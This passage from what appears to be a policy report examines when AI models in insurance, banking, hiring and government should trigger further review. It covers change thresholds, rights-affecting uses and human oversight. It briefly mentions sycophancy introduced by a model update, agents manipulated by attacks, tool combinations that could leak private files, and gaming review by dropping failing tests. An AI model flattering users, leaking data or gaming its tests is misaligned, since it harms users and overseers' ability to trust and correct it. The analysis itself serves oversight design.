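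Insurers that use no external consumer data are exempt from these duties, but must file a report before they start using it. This trigger is clear because an insurer can easily establish whether it uses such data, but it will miss discrimination that comes from other data. For health insurers, the definition of external consumer data excludes medical records, so a model that used only those records would be exempt even if it treated Black patients worse.

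Colorado found it harder to write the tests than to require them. It proposed a testing rule for life insurers in September 2023 and was still working on it in August 2024, when Gaul and Potesky wrote that the state was struggling to choose suitable statistical measures.

New York left that choice to insurers. Its July 2024 circular letter applies to AI and external consumer data in pricing and underwriting, which means deciding whom to insure and on what terms. Gaul and Potesky set out the steps:

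1. The insurer checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group compared with similar customers. If it finds no sign of one, it can stop.
2. If it finds one, it looks for a legitimate and lawful reason. If there is none, it changes the system and returns to step 1.
3. If there is a good reason, it searches for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs. If it finds one, it makes the change and returns to step 1. Otherwise it keeps managing the risk and repeats the search at least once a year.

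Insurers should test a system before using it, regularly afterwards, and whenever they materially change it. The letter specifies what they should look for and what happens next, but not how large a difference has to be before it counts.

The number of customers affects what such a test can detect. Suppose a model refuses 12% of applicants from one group and 8% of similar applicants from another. Chance alone would often produce that gap with 100 people in each group, but almost never with 10,000. A small trial that finds no discrimination is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair, and the insurer should repeat the test as more people apply.

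### From advising staff to denying claims

At first, Larkfield's model only summarised each claim file for the staff who decided whether to pay. Then it began to recommend a decision, and finally Larkfield let it deny claims on its own. The company operates in Colorado and New York, and in the EU through a subsidiary. The last step changes Larkfield's position under each set of rules as follows.

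| Rules | Model recommends, staff decide | Model denies claims unaided |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC bulletin | Applies, because the model supports a decision | Human involvement falls to zero, so controls should be stronger |
| NAIC draft questions | Augmentation, with direct consumer impact | Automation, with direct consumer impact; belongs in Exhibit C if Larkfield rates it high-risk |
| EIOPA | Larkfield assesses the impact on customers and on itself | Autonomy rises, which calls for a fuller assessment and stronger safeguards |
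| Colorado | Applies if the model uses external consumer data | No change |
| New York | Does not apply to claims | No change |

Letting the model decide claims without staff doesn't change the kind of decision or the harm from each wrongful denial, but it may increase the number of wrongful denials. If the model wrongly recommends denying 1% of 200,000 claims and staff catch half of those errors, 1,000 customers lose money they are owed while staff decide, and 2,000 do once the model acts alone. Neither the NAIC nor EIOPA specifies what review should come before the switch or who should approve it, so Larkfield has to write that trigger itself.

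Colorado also has a rule for health insurers that use external data, or a model that relies on it, to help decide whether to refuse or modify care that a patient or doctor has asked them to authorise. A healthcare provider acting for the insurer must be "ultimately responsible" for the decision. The Colorado Division of Insurance does not specify whether the provider must review every case, but a cautious insurer would assume so, since few doctors would want to answer for a refusal they had never seen. The rule covers requests made before or during treatment, so it would not protect a patient who claims the money back afterwards.

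The early, summarising stage deserves more attention than it gets. The NAIC's draft questions class it as support with no direct consumer impact. But if the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the employee may deny a claim that the full file would have justified. The 2023 bulletin handles this better because it covers AI that informs a decision.

Larkfield could also let the model pay claims on its own but send every proposed denial to a person. The insurer has a strong incentive to find and fix faults that cause wrongful payments, because it loses money on them. When a claim is wrongly denied, the customer bears the loss and may not know enough to complain.

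### Do insurers apply the factors?

There is little evidence that insurance rules weigh harm to customers, human involvement and scale. The August update on the 12-state pilot on AI oversight in insurance covered its progress and timetable but not the examiners' findings. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, thought regulators mostly wanted "to get smart about how insurers are using AI". Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported that in November 2026 California, one of the pilot states, was seeking information from insurers about their use of AI.

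According to the NAIC minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators at the August meeting that insurers usually say they do not use AI for underwriting or, if they do, that they monitor it. Imsirovic said that insurers use AI in claims to write summaries for staff, and that AI agents were mostly in early pilots and low-stakes roles. If so, few insurers have yet gone as far as Larkfield, though one that had would probably be reluctant to disclose it.

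When asked about governance, insurers most consistently told Imsirovic that a human was in the loop. Most of this came from conversations, and Imsirovic had not seen much documentation. Imsirovic also described how companies gradually get into trouble: a pilot works, more people start using the tool, it spreads to new tasks, and people notice only later that the process around it never caught up.

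Imsirovic suggested asking insurers for an example in which a person challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. Examiners could also ask how often this happened. If Larkfield's staff had been catching half of the model's 2,000 wrongful denials, its records would contain about 1,000 corrections a year.

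## When does a change to an approved model reopen the review?

Reviewers approve a model as it stands on a particular day, for the uses they know about. Afterwards its owners retrain it, correct errors, give it new data and find new uses for it. If every change reopened the review, reviewers would do little else, and owners would put off useful repairs. Without any further review, though, the approval would soon describe an outdated version of the model.

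A rule about changes must define what counts as a change, how large a change must be to reopen the review, and how to treat small changes that add up. Canadian and American supervisors mostly use words to describe which changes matter. EU rules for banks add numerical thresholds, and EU rules for insurers also cover small changes that accumulate.

### What counts as a change

OSFI expects a bank or insurer to reconsider a model's risk rating after a "trigger event", such as a fall in performance or a material change in the model's use, data or infrastructure. It separately lists events that should prompt an independent review of the model, including changes to its algorithms or parameters, errors that exceed a set limit, new data sources and scheduled review dates.

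A new use appears only on the list for ratings. A bank that puts a model to a new use could therefore raise the model's rating but wait until the next scheduled review to check whether the model suits that use.

The Federal Reserve addresses this case more directly, saying that a bank extending a model beyond its original application should consider analysing the new use and its limitations, and check whether the existing controls are still adequate. The analyst's forecast of branch visits may be good enough for planning staff holidays but useless for deciding which branches to close, which depends on where customers will be in ten years. If only changes to the model's code reopened the review, the bank could put the forecast to this new use without one.

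A model can also change without the bank doing anything. OSFI wants institutions to monitor outside dependencies, including version updates, and to have a process for AI models that reset their own parameters. This matters for any company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model, because the supplier may suddenly replace it.

Neither supervisor gives a figure for how large a change has to be.

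### How large a change must be

EU banks can get permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against bad loans. These models feed into a figure called risk-weighted exposure, in which riskier loans count for more. A €100,000 loan with a weight of 50%, for example, adds €50,000. A lower total means the bank has to hold less capital, so banks have a reason to favor model changes that reduce the total.

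The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets these thresholds:

| Effect of the change on risk-weighted exposure for credit risk | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Falls by 1.5% or more across the whole banking group | Get permission first |
| Falls by 15% or more within the range of loans the model covers | Get permission first |
| Falls by 5% or more within that range | Notify the supervisor at least two months ahead |
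| Falls by less, or rises | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

Some changes need permission or advance notice regardless of their numerical effect, and a bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the strictest category that might apply. To measure the effect, the bank runs the old and new versions of the model on the same loans at the same date, so that new lending doesn't distort the comparison.

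Which of the two tests for permission a change triggers first depends on how much of the group's total the model covers. The change triggers the 15% test first if the model covers less than a tenth of the total, and the 1.5% test first if it covers more. A model that covers half the total needs permission after a fall of only 3% within its range, because that lowers the group's total by 1.5%.

The thresholds apply only to falls in the total, presumably because a bank has little to gain from overstating its risk. But a change can raise the total and still make the model worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

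These thresholds were still in force in July 2026, and a planned revision would keep them. The European Banking Authority (EBA) published the final draft of that revision, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), in March 2026, and the European Commission has to endorse it before it becomes law. The draft shortens the list of changes that always need permission. The EBA found that supervisors received so many requests under the existing list that they had too little time to investigate problems they had noticed themselves. Banks and other respondents complained that approval had sometimes taken several years, which kept models with known faults in use.

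Under the draft, a bank would still need permission for a fundamental redesign, such as replacing a simple formula with a neural network, even if the total barely changed. Many lesser changes would need permission only if they crossed a numerical threshold. The EBA considered relying on numerical thresholds alone but estimated that this would exempt about 70% of the changes that currently need permission. It thought that went too far, partly because the effects of a redesign may not appear until economic conditions change. It also rejected lower thresholds, which it expected to produce mostly false alarms.

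Under the draft, a bank would also need permission to extend a model to new kinds of loan unless it could prove that the data behind the model were representative of those loans. Even with that proof, it would need permission if the new loans added 15% or more to the risk-weighted exposure the model already covered. The EBA reasons that a model may perform badly on loans it was not built for, and that this matters more as the extension grows. This rule is a firmer version of the Federal Reserve's advice on new uses, with the burden of proof on the bank.

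### One large change or four small ones

A hypothetical bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposure, and its small-business loan model covers €5 billion of it. The bank redesigns the model, which lowers the €5 billion by €800 million. The bank needs permission for the change because the reduction is 16% of the exposure the model covers, even though it is only 0.8% of the bank's total.

Suppose the bank instead makes four changes, three months apart, and each lowers the figure by €200 million.

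| Change | Figure afterwards | Fall from the previous version | Fall from the last approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4.8 billion | 4.0% | 4% |
| 2 | €4.6 billion | 4.2% | 8% |
| 3 | €4.4 billion | 4.3% | 12% |
| 4 | €4.2 billion | 4.5% | 16% |

Individually, none of the four changes reaches even the 5% threshold for advance notice. Unless one is a type that requires permission or advance notice regardless of size, the bank can make all four and report them afterwards.

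The European Commission forbids banks to split one material change into several smaller ones. Under the EBA draft, modifications of the same nature count as one change, and so do different modifications made at the same time. If a rollout takes more than a year, however, the bank may submit a phased plan and test each phase separately.

Four unrelated changes made in different months would still count separately. Together, changes such as one team correcting data and another dropping a variable could lead the bank to the same 16% fall without anyone planning it. A ban on splitting changes wouldn't prevent this, because nobody would have split a larger change.

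A similar gap arises when one change affects several models. The EBA would have banks apply the 1.5% test to each model separately, partly to reduce their workload. Suppose a change affects five models that each cover a fifth of a bank's total, and lowers the figure for each by 7%. The bank's total would also fall by 7%, but each model would account for only 1.4 percentage points of that fall. The bank would therefore have to give two months' notice but would not need permission under the numerical tests.

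### How insurers add up small changes

Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, handles the four small changes better. An insurer that calculates its required capital with its own model must have a policy for changing that model, and the supervisor approves the policy along with the model. According to EIOPA's *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models*, major changes need the supervisor's approval in advance, but minor changes that follow the insurer's policy do not.

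The insurer's policy also has to specify when a combination of minor changes becomes a major one. Under the guidelines in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/019* (2014), the insurer normally measures the combination against the last version its supervisor approved, and reports the cumulative effect at least every quarter. If the bank in the example had to follow this rule with a 15% threshold, its fourth change would need approval, because the model would then be 16% away from the approved version.

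Changes can also cancel out. Suppose the bank's third change had raised the figure by €200 million instead of lowering it. The net fall would never have passed 8%, even after four changes. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) suggests that insurers add up the sizes of the changes and ignore their direction, unless they can show why two changes should offset each other. By that method, the bank still reaches 16% with its fourth change.

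The PRA's approach has its own weakness, because insurers can restart the count every year. If the bank lowered the figure by 12% each year, the count would never reach 15%, but after three years the figure would be 32% lower than in the approved version. The PRA reviews insurers' reports of minor changes and encourages them to discuss the accumulated changes before resetting the count. It would be safer to restart the count only after someone has reviewed the whole model.

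EIOPA doesn't fix the thresholds, so each insurer has to propose and defend its own. The Dutch central bank (DNB) looked at insurers' draft policies before Solvency II took effect and found widely varying numerical thresholds, none backed by reasons. DNB's *Guidance for Model Changes under Solvency II* recommends a dry run to see which changes a proposed threshold would catch. The PRA similarly expects insurers that want new thresholds to test them against past changes.

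DNB also called the effect on required capital a "crude indicator", because an insurer can adopt a completely different method that barely changes the figure at first. EIOPA therefore expects insurers to use several other indicators too. The PRA's examples include a fundamental change of method, whatever its effect on capital, and a change that someone above a certain rank must approve. That last indicator is easy to apply, but it gives a manager a reason to describe a change as small enough to approve alone.

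An insurer also needs approval to change the policy itself. Otherwise it could raise its threshold from 15% to 30% just before the fourth change.

### An AI model updated every few weeks

Suppose the developer of Osprey, the invented assistant, releases an update every three weeks, or about 17 a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/460* (2015) gives insurance supervisors six months to decide on a complete application. If a supervisor took the full six months to review one Osprey update, the developer would release eight more in the meantime. The PRA also normally expects no more than one application a year from each insurer.

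DNB suggested that for models that need frequent recalibration, the supervisor could approve the process for updating the model rather than each update. The insurer defines in advance how often it will update the model, by what method, within what limits and under whose control. Updates that follow the process don't count as model changes, but any change to the process does. DNB warned against applying such a process blindly, because unexpected data can make the method unsuitable.

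Osprey's developer could do the same for routine updates. Reviewers would approve the kinds of training data, the tests each version must pass and the limits on how much the results may change. An update outside those limits would get a full review. This is probably the only way to combine frequent updates with serious reviews, but it depends heavily on the tests, because nobody would look closely at an update that passes them.

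The EBA is stricter. When respondents to its consultation worried about the burden on machine-learning models, it replied that a bank must classify every update to a model used to calculate its capital requirements. It also expects such updates to be rare, because credit risk isn't supposed to change quickly. An AI developer can't assume that updates will be rare when they are meant to add abilities.

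Measuring the size of an update is the harder problem. A bank can express nearly any change to its credit models as a change in one figure in euros, and decreases are what need watching. Osprey has no such figure, so its developer would have to use several substitutes.

The developer could compare each new version's test scores with those of the last version that reviewers examined in full, and reopen the review if a score moved by more than a set amount. The direction that matters depends on the test. A higher score for hacking is a warning, and so is a lower score for refusing dangerous requests.

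Scores also move by chance, which makes the PRA's method of adding up changes risky here. Suppose Osprey gets about half the answers right on a test of 400 questions, and the developer draws a fresh set of questions for each version. Even if the model never changed, the gap between consecutive scores would average almost three points, and the sizes of 17 such gaps would add up to about 48 points in a year. Comparing each version with the last reviewed one, using the same questions for both, is better. EIOPA's *Changes to the internal model* similarly requires insurers to compare a model's results before and after a material change for the same valuation date.

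An overall score can also stay the same while individual answers change. The EBA's draft has a good way to detect this when a bank changes its definition of default, the point at which it treats a borrower as having failed to pay. The bank counts the borrowers whose status switches in either direction and divides by the number who were in default before the change. The bank sets the threshold for a significant change.

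Osprey's developer could apply the same calculation to refusals. Suppose the reviewed version refuses 200 of 1,000 test requests. The new version also refuses 200, but it answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is still 20%, but 60 decisions have switched, equal to 30% of the original number of refusals. Reviewers should look first at the 30 requests that Osprey now answers, since one of them might be a request for help with a weapon. Some decisions will switch at random, so the developer should also run the old version twice to see how many switch when nothing has changed.

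Neither measure catches a quality that nobody tests for, such as the excessive flattery that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o introduced in 2025.

AI developers often base their change triggers on capability, but a model can gain a tool without scoring higher on any test. If Osprey could previously only draft emails and can now send them, its scores may stay the same even though a mistake can do much more damage. The PRA (2024) expects insurers to treat adding a new risk to a model as a major change, though it allows exceptions, for example when the risk falls within a category the model already covers. Applied to AI models, the same logic could make connecting Osprey to a second calendar app a minor change if reviewers had already approved the first, but connecting it to a bank account would always reopen the review.

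**New user groups.** The EBA's draft rule on extensions carries over well here. Osprey's developer tested the model on requests typical of office workers and now wants to offer it to schools. Under the rule, the review would reopen unless the developer could show that those tests represent what children will ask and how they will react to the answers. A numerical threshold would be a weak substitute for that proof. If Osprey has ten million weekly users, 50,000 pupils would add only 0.5%, far below the EBA's 15%, even though the tests might show almost nothing about how Osprey responds to a 12-year-old.

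The developer could keep a separate running total for each of these substitutes, measured from the last full review, and reopen the review when any total crosses its limit. Adding them together would be a mistake, because nobody knows how many points on a hacking test equal one new tool. The developer would also need a limit on the number of new tools, since tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For example, a model that can read private files, browse the web and send messages could leak the files to a stranger, although each tool might have looked minor when the developer added it.

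Companies that build on Osprey need their own rule for handling changes to the model. An update that barely moves Osprey's average scores could still ruin its performance at one customer's task, such as reading handwritten insurance claims. If the developer allows it, that customer can stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one. Otherwise, it should rerun its tests after every update and have a way to stop using the model if the model fails.

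Finally, someone has to watch for changes to the tests. The EBA's draft would require banks to give notice before they remove a test of a model's performance or lower the standard for passing it, but would let them report stricter tests afterwards. Osprey's developer should be at least as careful with the tests that determine whether an update counts as routine. Otherwise, a team that is late with an update could drop the test it keeps failing and release the update without reopening the review.

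## When should effects on people's rights trigger more review?

The US government, the EU and Microsoft all treat rights-affecting uses of AI as a reason for deeper review. These uses can change someone's legal position or their access to things like work, credit, housing, care or liberty. A developer can see when it changes its own model, but it may not notice when a customer starts using an unchanged model to decide who gets a job, a flat or a benefit payment.

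The main argument for this trigger is that the people who bear the harm did not choose the system. A job applicant, for example, usually can't stop an employer from scoring applications with software, and may never find out. The harm can also be severe and hard to reverse. If an agency wrongly stops a family's housing benefit, the family may be evicted, and repaying the money six months later would not reverse the eviction.

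An average error rate can also hide unequal harm. A model that wrongly rejects 3% of 1,000 applicants seems fairly accurate, but it could be wrongly rejecting 2% of the 900 people in a majority group and 12% of the 100 in a minority group.

However, a developer that relied on this trigger alone would miss many risks. Osprey's ability to write malicious code would not set it off, because that ability does not involve a decision about an applicant. A chatbot that encourages lonely users to depend on it would not set it off either. Microsoft has a separate policy for that risk, which covers open-ended conversations in which the software remembers the user.

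The trigger can also be too broad. An agency that uses AI to correct the spelling in its refusal letters is using AI in a decision that affects people's rights, but the AI doesn't influence who gets refused. A workable rule therefore has to specify how closely the AI's output must be connected to the decision.

### What changed in the American rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Under the Biden administration, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. Under the Trump administration, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21.

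| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | A single category, "high-impact" |
| Definition | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Much the same |
| Listed uses are presumed to count if the AI | controls or significantly influences the outcome | is a principal basis for the decision |
| Who can rule out a listed use | Only the agency's chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
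| When OMB hears about it | Within 30 days | On request |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
| People affected by a decision | Notice of adverse decisions, human review and, where practicable, an opt-out | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |

The definition barely changed, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises that much of the earlier structure survived. Agencies must still test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects and get a review from someone who did not help develop it. They had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

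The change to the list of presumed uses could let agencies avoid the presumption altogether. Suppose an agency uses AI to give each benefit claim a fraud score, and a caseworker considers the score along with four other factors. Both lists include benefit fraud detection. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied if the score significantly influenced the outcome, and the chief AI officer then had to justify any exception. Under M-25-21, the agency can argue that the score is only one of five factors, and so not a principal basis for the decision. If that is right, the presumption never applies. Agencies now have to settle what counts as a principal basis, the hardest part of the definition, before they can use a list that was meant to spare them from arguing about the definition.

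The new list is also shorter and no longer includes screening tenants, detecting cheating by students or matching children with adoptive parents. These uses can still meet the definition, which covers education and housing, but an agency no longer has to explain in writing why one of them does not meet it.

M-25-21 is broader in one respect. Its definition isn't limited to decisions about a specific person or organisation, as the old definition of rights-impacting AI was, so it could cover a model that an agency relies on to decide which towns lose a benefits office.

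Agencies can also ask for a waiver from a particular safeguard. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, after a written risk assessment. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid. This makes it harder for an agency to skip one safeguard on a high-impact system than to skip them all by deciding that the system isn't high-impact. A sensible rule would make that decision at least as hard as getting a waiver.

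Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, along with summaries of their waivers and of their decisions to rule out listed uses. Readers can use these records to count how often an agency overrides the presumption, but not how often it decided that the presumption never applied because its AI was not a principal basis.

Neither memo covers AI that is part of a national security system. When OMB consulted on the first memo, some commenters feared that agencies would cite a trivial security purpose to exempt AI used in policing and immigration, according to OMB's (2024) summary of the comments.

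### Europe's list and its exemption

The EU's AI Act applies a similar list to companies as well as governments. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In each area, it names specific uses, such as filtering job applications. Anyone who sells a system for one of these "high-risk" uses must manage its risks, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it.

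A system for a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- look for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marks, without replacing the human assessment
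- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating things about a person, such as their finances, behaviour or performance at work. This is the best part of the European test because it depends on what the software does rather than on how heavily staff say they rely on it. A tool that scores job applicants on their likely performance stays on the list even if managers read the applications afterwards.

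The exemption for preparatory work is much easier to abuse. A supplier could argue that a tool for summarising asylum applications only prepares the file for an official. But an incomplete summary could lead to a wrongful refusal, as it could with Larkfield's insurance claims.

The supplier decides whether its system is exempt, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, so inspectors will at least have a list of exemptions to check. They will have to wait for that list because EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The agreed dates are now 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

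### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses

Microsoft has reviewed what it calls Sensitive Uses since 2019. Its staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of such uses, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme. A case qualifies if the foreseeable use or misuse of a system could:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities
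- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

Including misuse makes this test stricter than one based on the intended purpose. A team could not avoid review by saying it designed a camera system to count shoppers if a customer could foreseeably use it to identify protesters.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, almost a quarter of the more than 1,900 since 2019. The trigger is clearly being used, but these totals don't show how many cases teams failed to submit or how often a review changed a product.

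The Sensitive Uses case totals also overstate how many uses affect people's rights in the ordinary sense. More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents, computer-operating software or autonomous features in office tools. One was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings. It qualified because of its agentic capabilities, and the main risks that reviewers identified were attacks that manipulate the agent, harmful content and inaccuracy. Microsoft seems to use Sensitive Uses as a general route to expert review, which is practical but means the totals include cases reviewed for other reasons.

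Nearly 30% of the cases were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft can review these uses because it helps build the systems and so knows what they are for. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model knows much less about how it will be used.

### Passing the trigger to customers

Developers of general-purpose models try to fill this gap by setting conditions for their customers. After the EU banned certain uses of AI in February 2025, Microsoft changed its contracts and code of conduct to forbid those uses, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). One banned use is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

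OpenAI and Anthropic also set conditions for legal but high-stakes uses. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine and migration. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 covers many of the same fields. It requires a qualified professional to check the model's output before anyone finalises it, and the customer to disclose its use of AI. These requirements apply only when the output is consumer-facing, not to dealings between businesses.

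That limit could exclude some of the people who most need protection. When the invented property firm used Osprey to rank rental applications, only the landlords saw the rankings. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the firm could argue that its product was not consumer-facing, even though it helped decide where tenants could live. A better rule would depend on whom the output affects, whether or not they see it.

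These policies also make the customer find someone to check each decision, but they don't require anyone to test whether the model is suitable for the job or treats one group worse than another. A letting agent who checks applications one at a time could approve every ranking without noticing that the model puts single mothers near the bottom. The developer could instead require customers in these fields to send it test results before they launch. It could then review the results, and it would learn what customers were using the model for.

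### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, provides the best evidence on whether these triggers fire. An employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" its judgement in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

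For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for posted audits and notices, searching as a job applicant would. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted audits and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices.

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have posted an audit where the students could not find it, and some may have decided that their tool fell outside the law. If only 18 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covered, all of them had published an audit, but if 200 did, only 9% had. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

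The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. They compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. But the law sets no minimum, and an employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use it in a lawsuit. Fines for a single violation would total at most $547,500 over a whole year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

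New York State's comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. City staff had reviewed published bias audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

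Even a more careful review of those 32 companies would have missed the employers that published nothing. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city had found the companies through publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants have the same trouble, so a system based on their complaints was unlikely to work well.

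Enforcement may improve now that the city has agreed to train its staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. The law firm WilmerHale, in a warning to clients titled *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), expects the department to be more aggressive under its new commissioner, who has more money and staff. But better enforcement won't help much if employers can still decide that the law does not apply to them.

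### How a deployer rules itself out

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over whether the New York law covers them as "unfettered". The city did try to define "substantially assist". Under its rules, a tool counts only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

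The weight an employer assigns to an AI's score can be very different from the score's influence. Suppose an employer gives the AI's score a weight of 40% and an interview a weight of 60%. The AI's scores range from 20 to 95, while the interviewers give everyone between 70 and 75. The interview can then move a candidate's total by at most 3 points (60% of 5), and the AI can move it by 30 (40% of 75). The AI largely decides who gets the job, even though the employer can truthfully say that it gave the interview more weight.

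Two employers could also use the same tool in almost the same way and have different duties. An employer that gives the AI's score 30% of the weight and no other criterion more than 25% must have the tool audited, while one that gives the AI's score and an interview 30% each does not. An applicant rejected by both would not know that only one had to check its tool for bias.

The phrase "principal basis" in the US federal rules is even less definite, because OMB does not explain how to measure it. Agencies that are unsure whether they need a review therefore have little guidance, and one that wants to avoid a review can easily argue that the AI's output was not the principal basis for its decision.

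Public bodies face the same temptation as employers. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* summarises a 2025 audit of four state agencies. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition from AI review, and another agency was not sure whether its tool was in scope. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) notes that New York City also depends on its agencies to report their own AI tools.

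An employer or agency could measure how much an AI influences its decisions by asking different staff to decide a sample of past cases again without seeing the AI's output. If 20% of the outcomes change, compared with 5% when both groups of staff see the output, the AI is probably making a substantial difference. This test would take some time and give only a rough result, but it would be better evidence than a manager's opinion of how much the team relies on the tool.

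It also helps to look at the people the AI screens out. If a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and managers read only the top 50, the tool alone has rejected the other 950, even though the managers can honestly say that they made every hiring decision themselves.

### Would broader wording flood reviewers?

A rule could avoid these arguments by covering any AI that informs a decision affecting people's rights, as American insurance regulators do in their 2023 bulletin. Critics usually reply that this would also cover search engines, translation tools and spreadsheets, leaving reviewers less time for the dangerous systems. The White House (2025) made a similar complaint when it replaced the Biden administration's rules, blaming "unnecessary bureaucracy" for slowing agencies' adoption of AI and promising to remove it.

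A serious objection to broad triggers is that they can overload reviewers, as Europe's bank supervisors found when requests to approve model changes piled up. Suppose an agency has 400 uses of AI and can carry out 60 full reviews a year. A narrow rule might catch 50 of those uses and a broad one 250. If all 250 needed a full review, the work would take more than four years, and reviewers would probably start skimming.

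But a broad trigger can start with a short check rather than a full review. Two-hour checks of all 250 uses would take 500 hours, less than a third of one person's working year. The reviewers could then choose the 60 uses that most needed a full review. The agency might still choose badly, but it would have looked at the other 190.

Microsoft already uses a similar process for generative AI. Staff answer a few fact-based questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit their product. Nearly 2,500 products and features went through these reviews in the year to June 2026. Canada's federal government also uses a questionnaire, but turns the answers into a score.

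A reviewer could ask whether the software scores or ranks people, whether staff see its output before they decide, and what happens to the people it ranks lowest. These factual questions leave less room for a convenient answer than asking whether the AI is a "principal basis" for a decision. Someone can still lie, but a false answer about a fact is easier to disprove than a generous interpretation of that phrase.

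An organisation that decides a use is out of scope should also have to file its answers with whoever enforces the rule. In New York, an employer that used a hiring tool but considered itself exempt would have to submit a page explaining why. The city could count those pages, pick 30 at random and ask those employers for demonstrations. An employer that used such a tool without filing anything would be breaking the law, however much weight it gave the tool's score.

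## When should limited human oversight trigger more review?

The American insurance bulletin, OSFI's guideline and New York City's hiring law are all less strict about an AI model when people play a larger part in its decisions. This approach relies on those people to notice and stop a bad output. Companies can test whether they would, but rarely have to.

### A reviewer on paper

Oversight is effective, rather than nominal, when the person assigned to watch a model has the time, information, skill and authority to stop it before harm follows. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

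Suppose a bank clerk must approve every payment that an AI agent proposes. The clerk sees the amount and the recipient but not the invoice, gets 400 requests a day, and needs a supervisor's permission to reject one. The clerk could stop very few of the wrong payments, even though the bank can truthfully say that a person approves each one.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires a person to be able to override a high-risk system, not just be present. Companies that use such systems must also assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. But Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the Act doesn't specify how these people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

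*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a definition by Sterz and colleagues under which an effective overseer must also intend to do the job well. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing a queue has a reason to approve items without checking them carefully.

### What a company can count

Four measures show how much oversight an agent actually gets: how long it runs between human checks, how many of its actions people approve without reading, how many of those actions cannot be undone, and how far a failure can spread.

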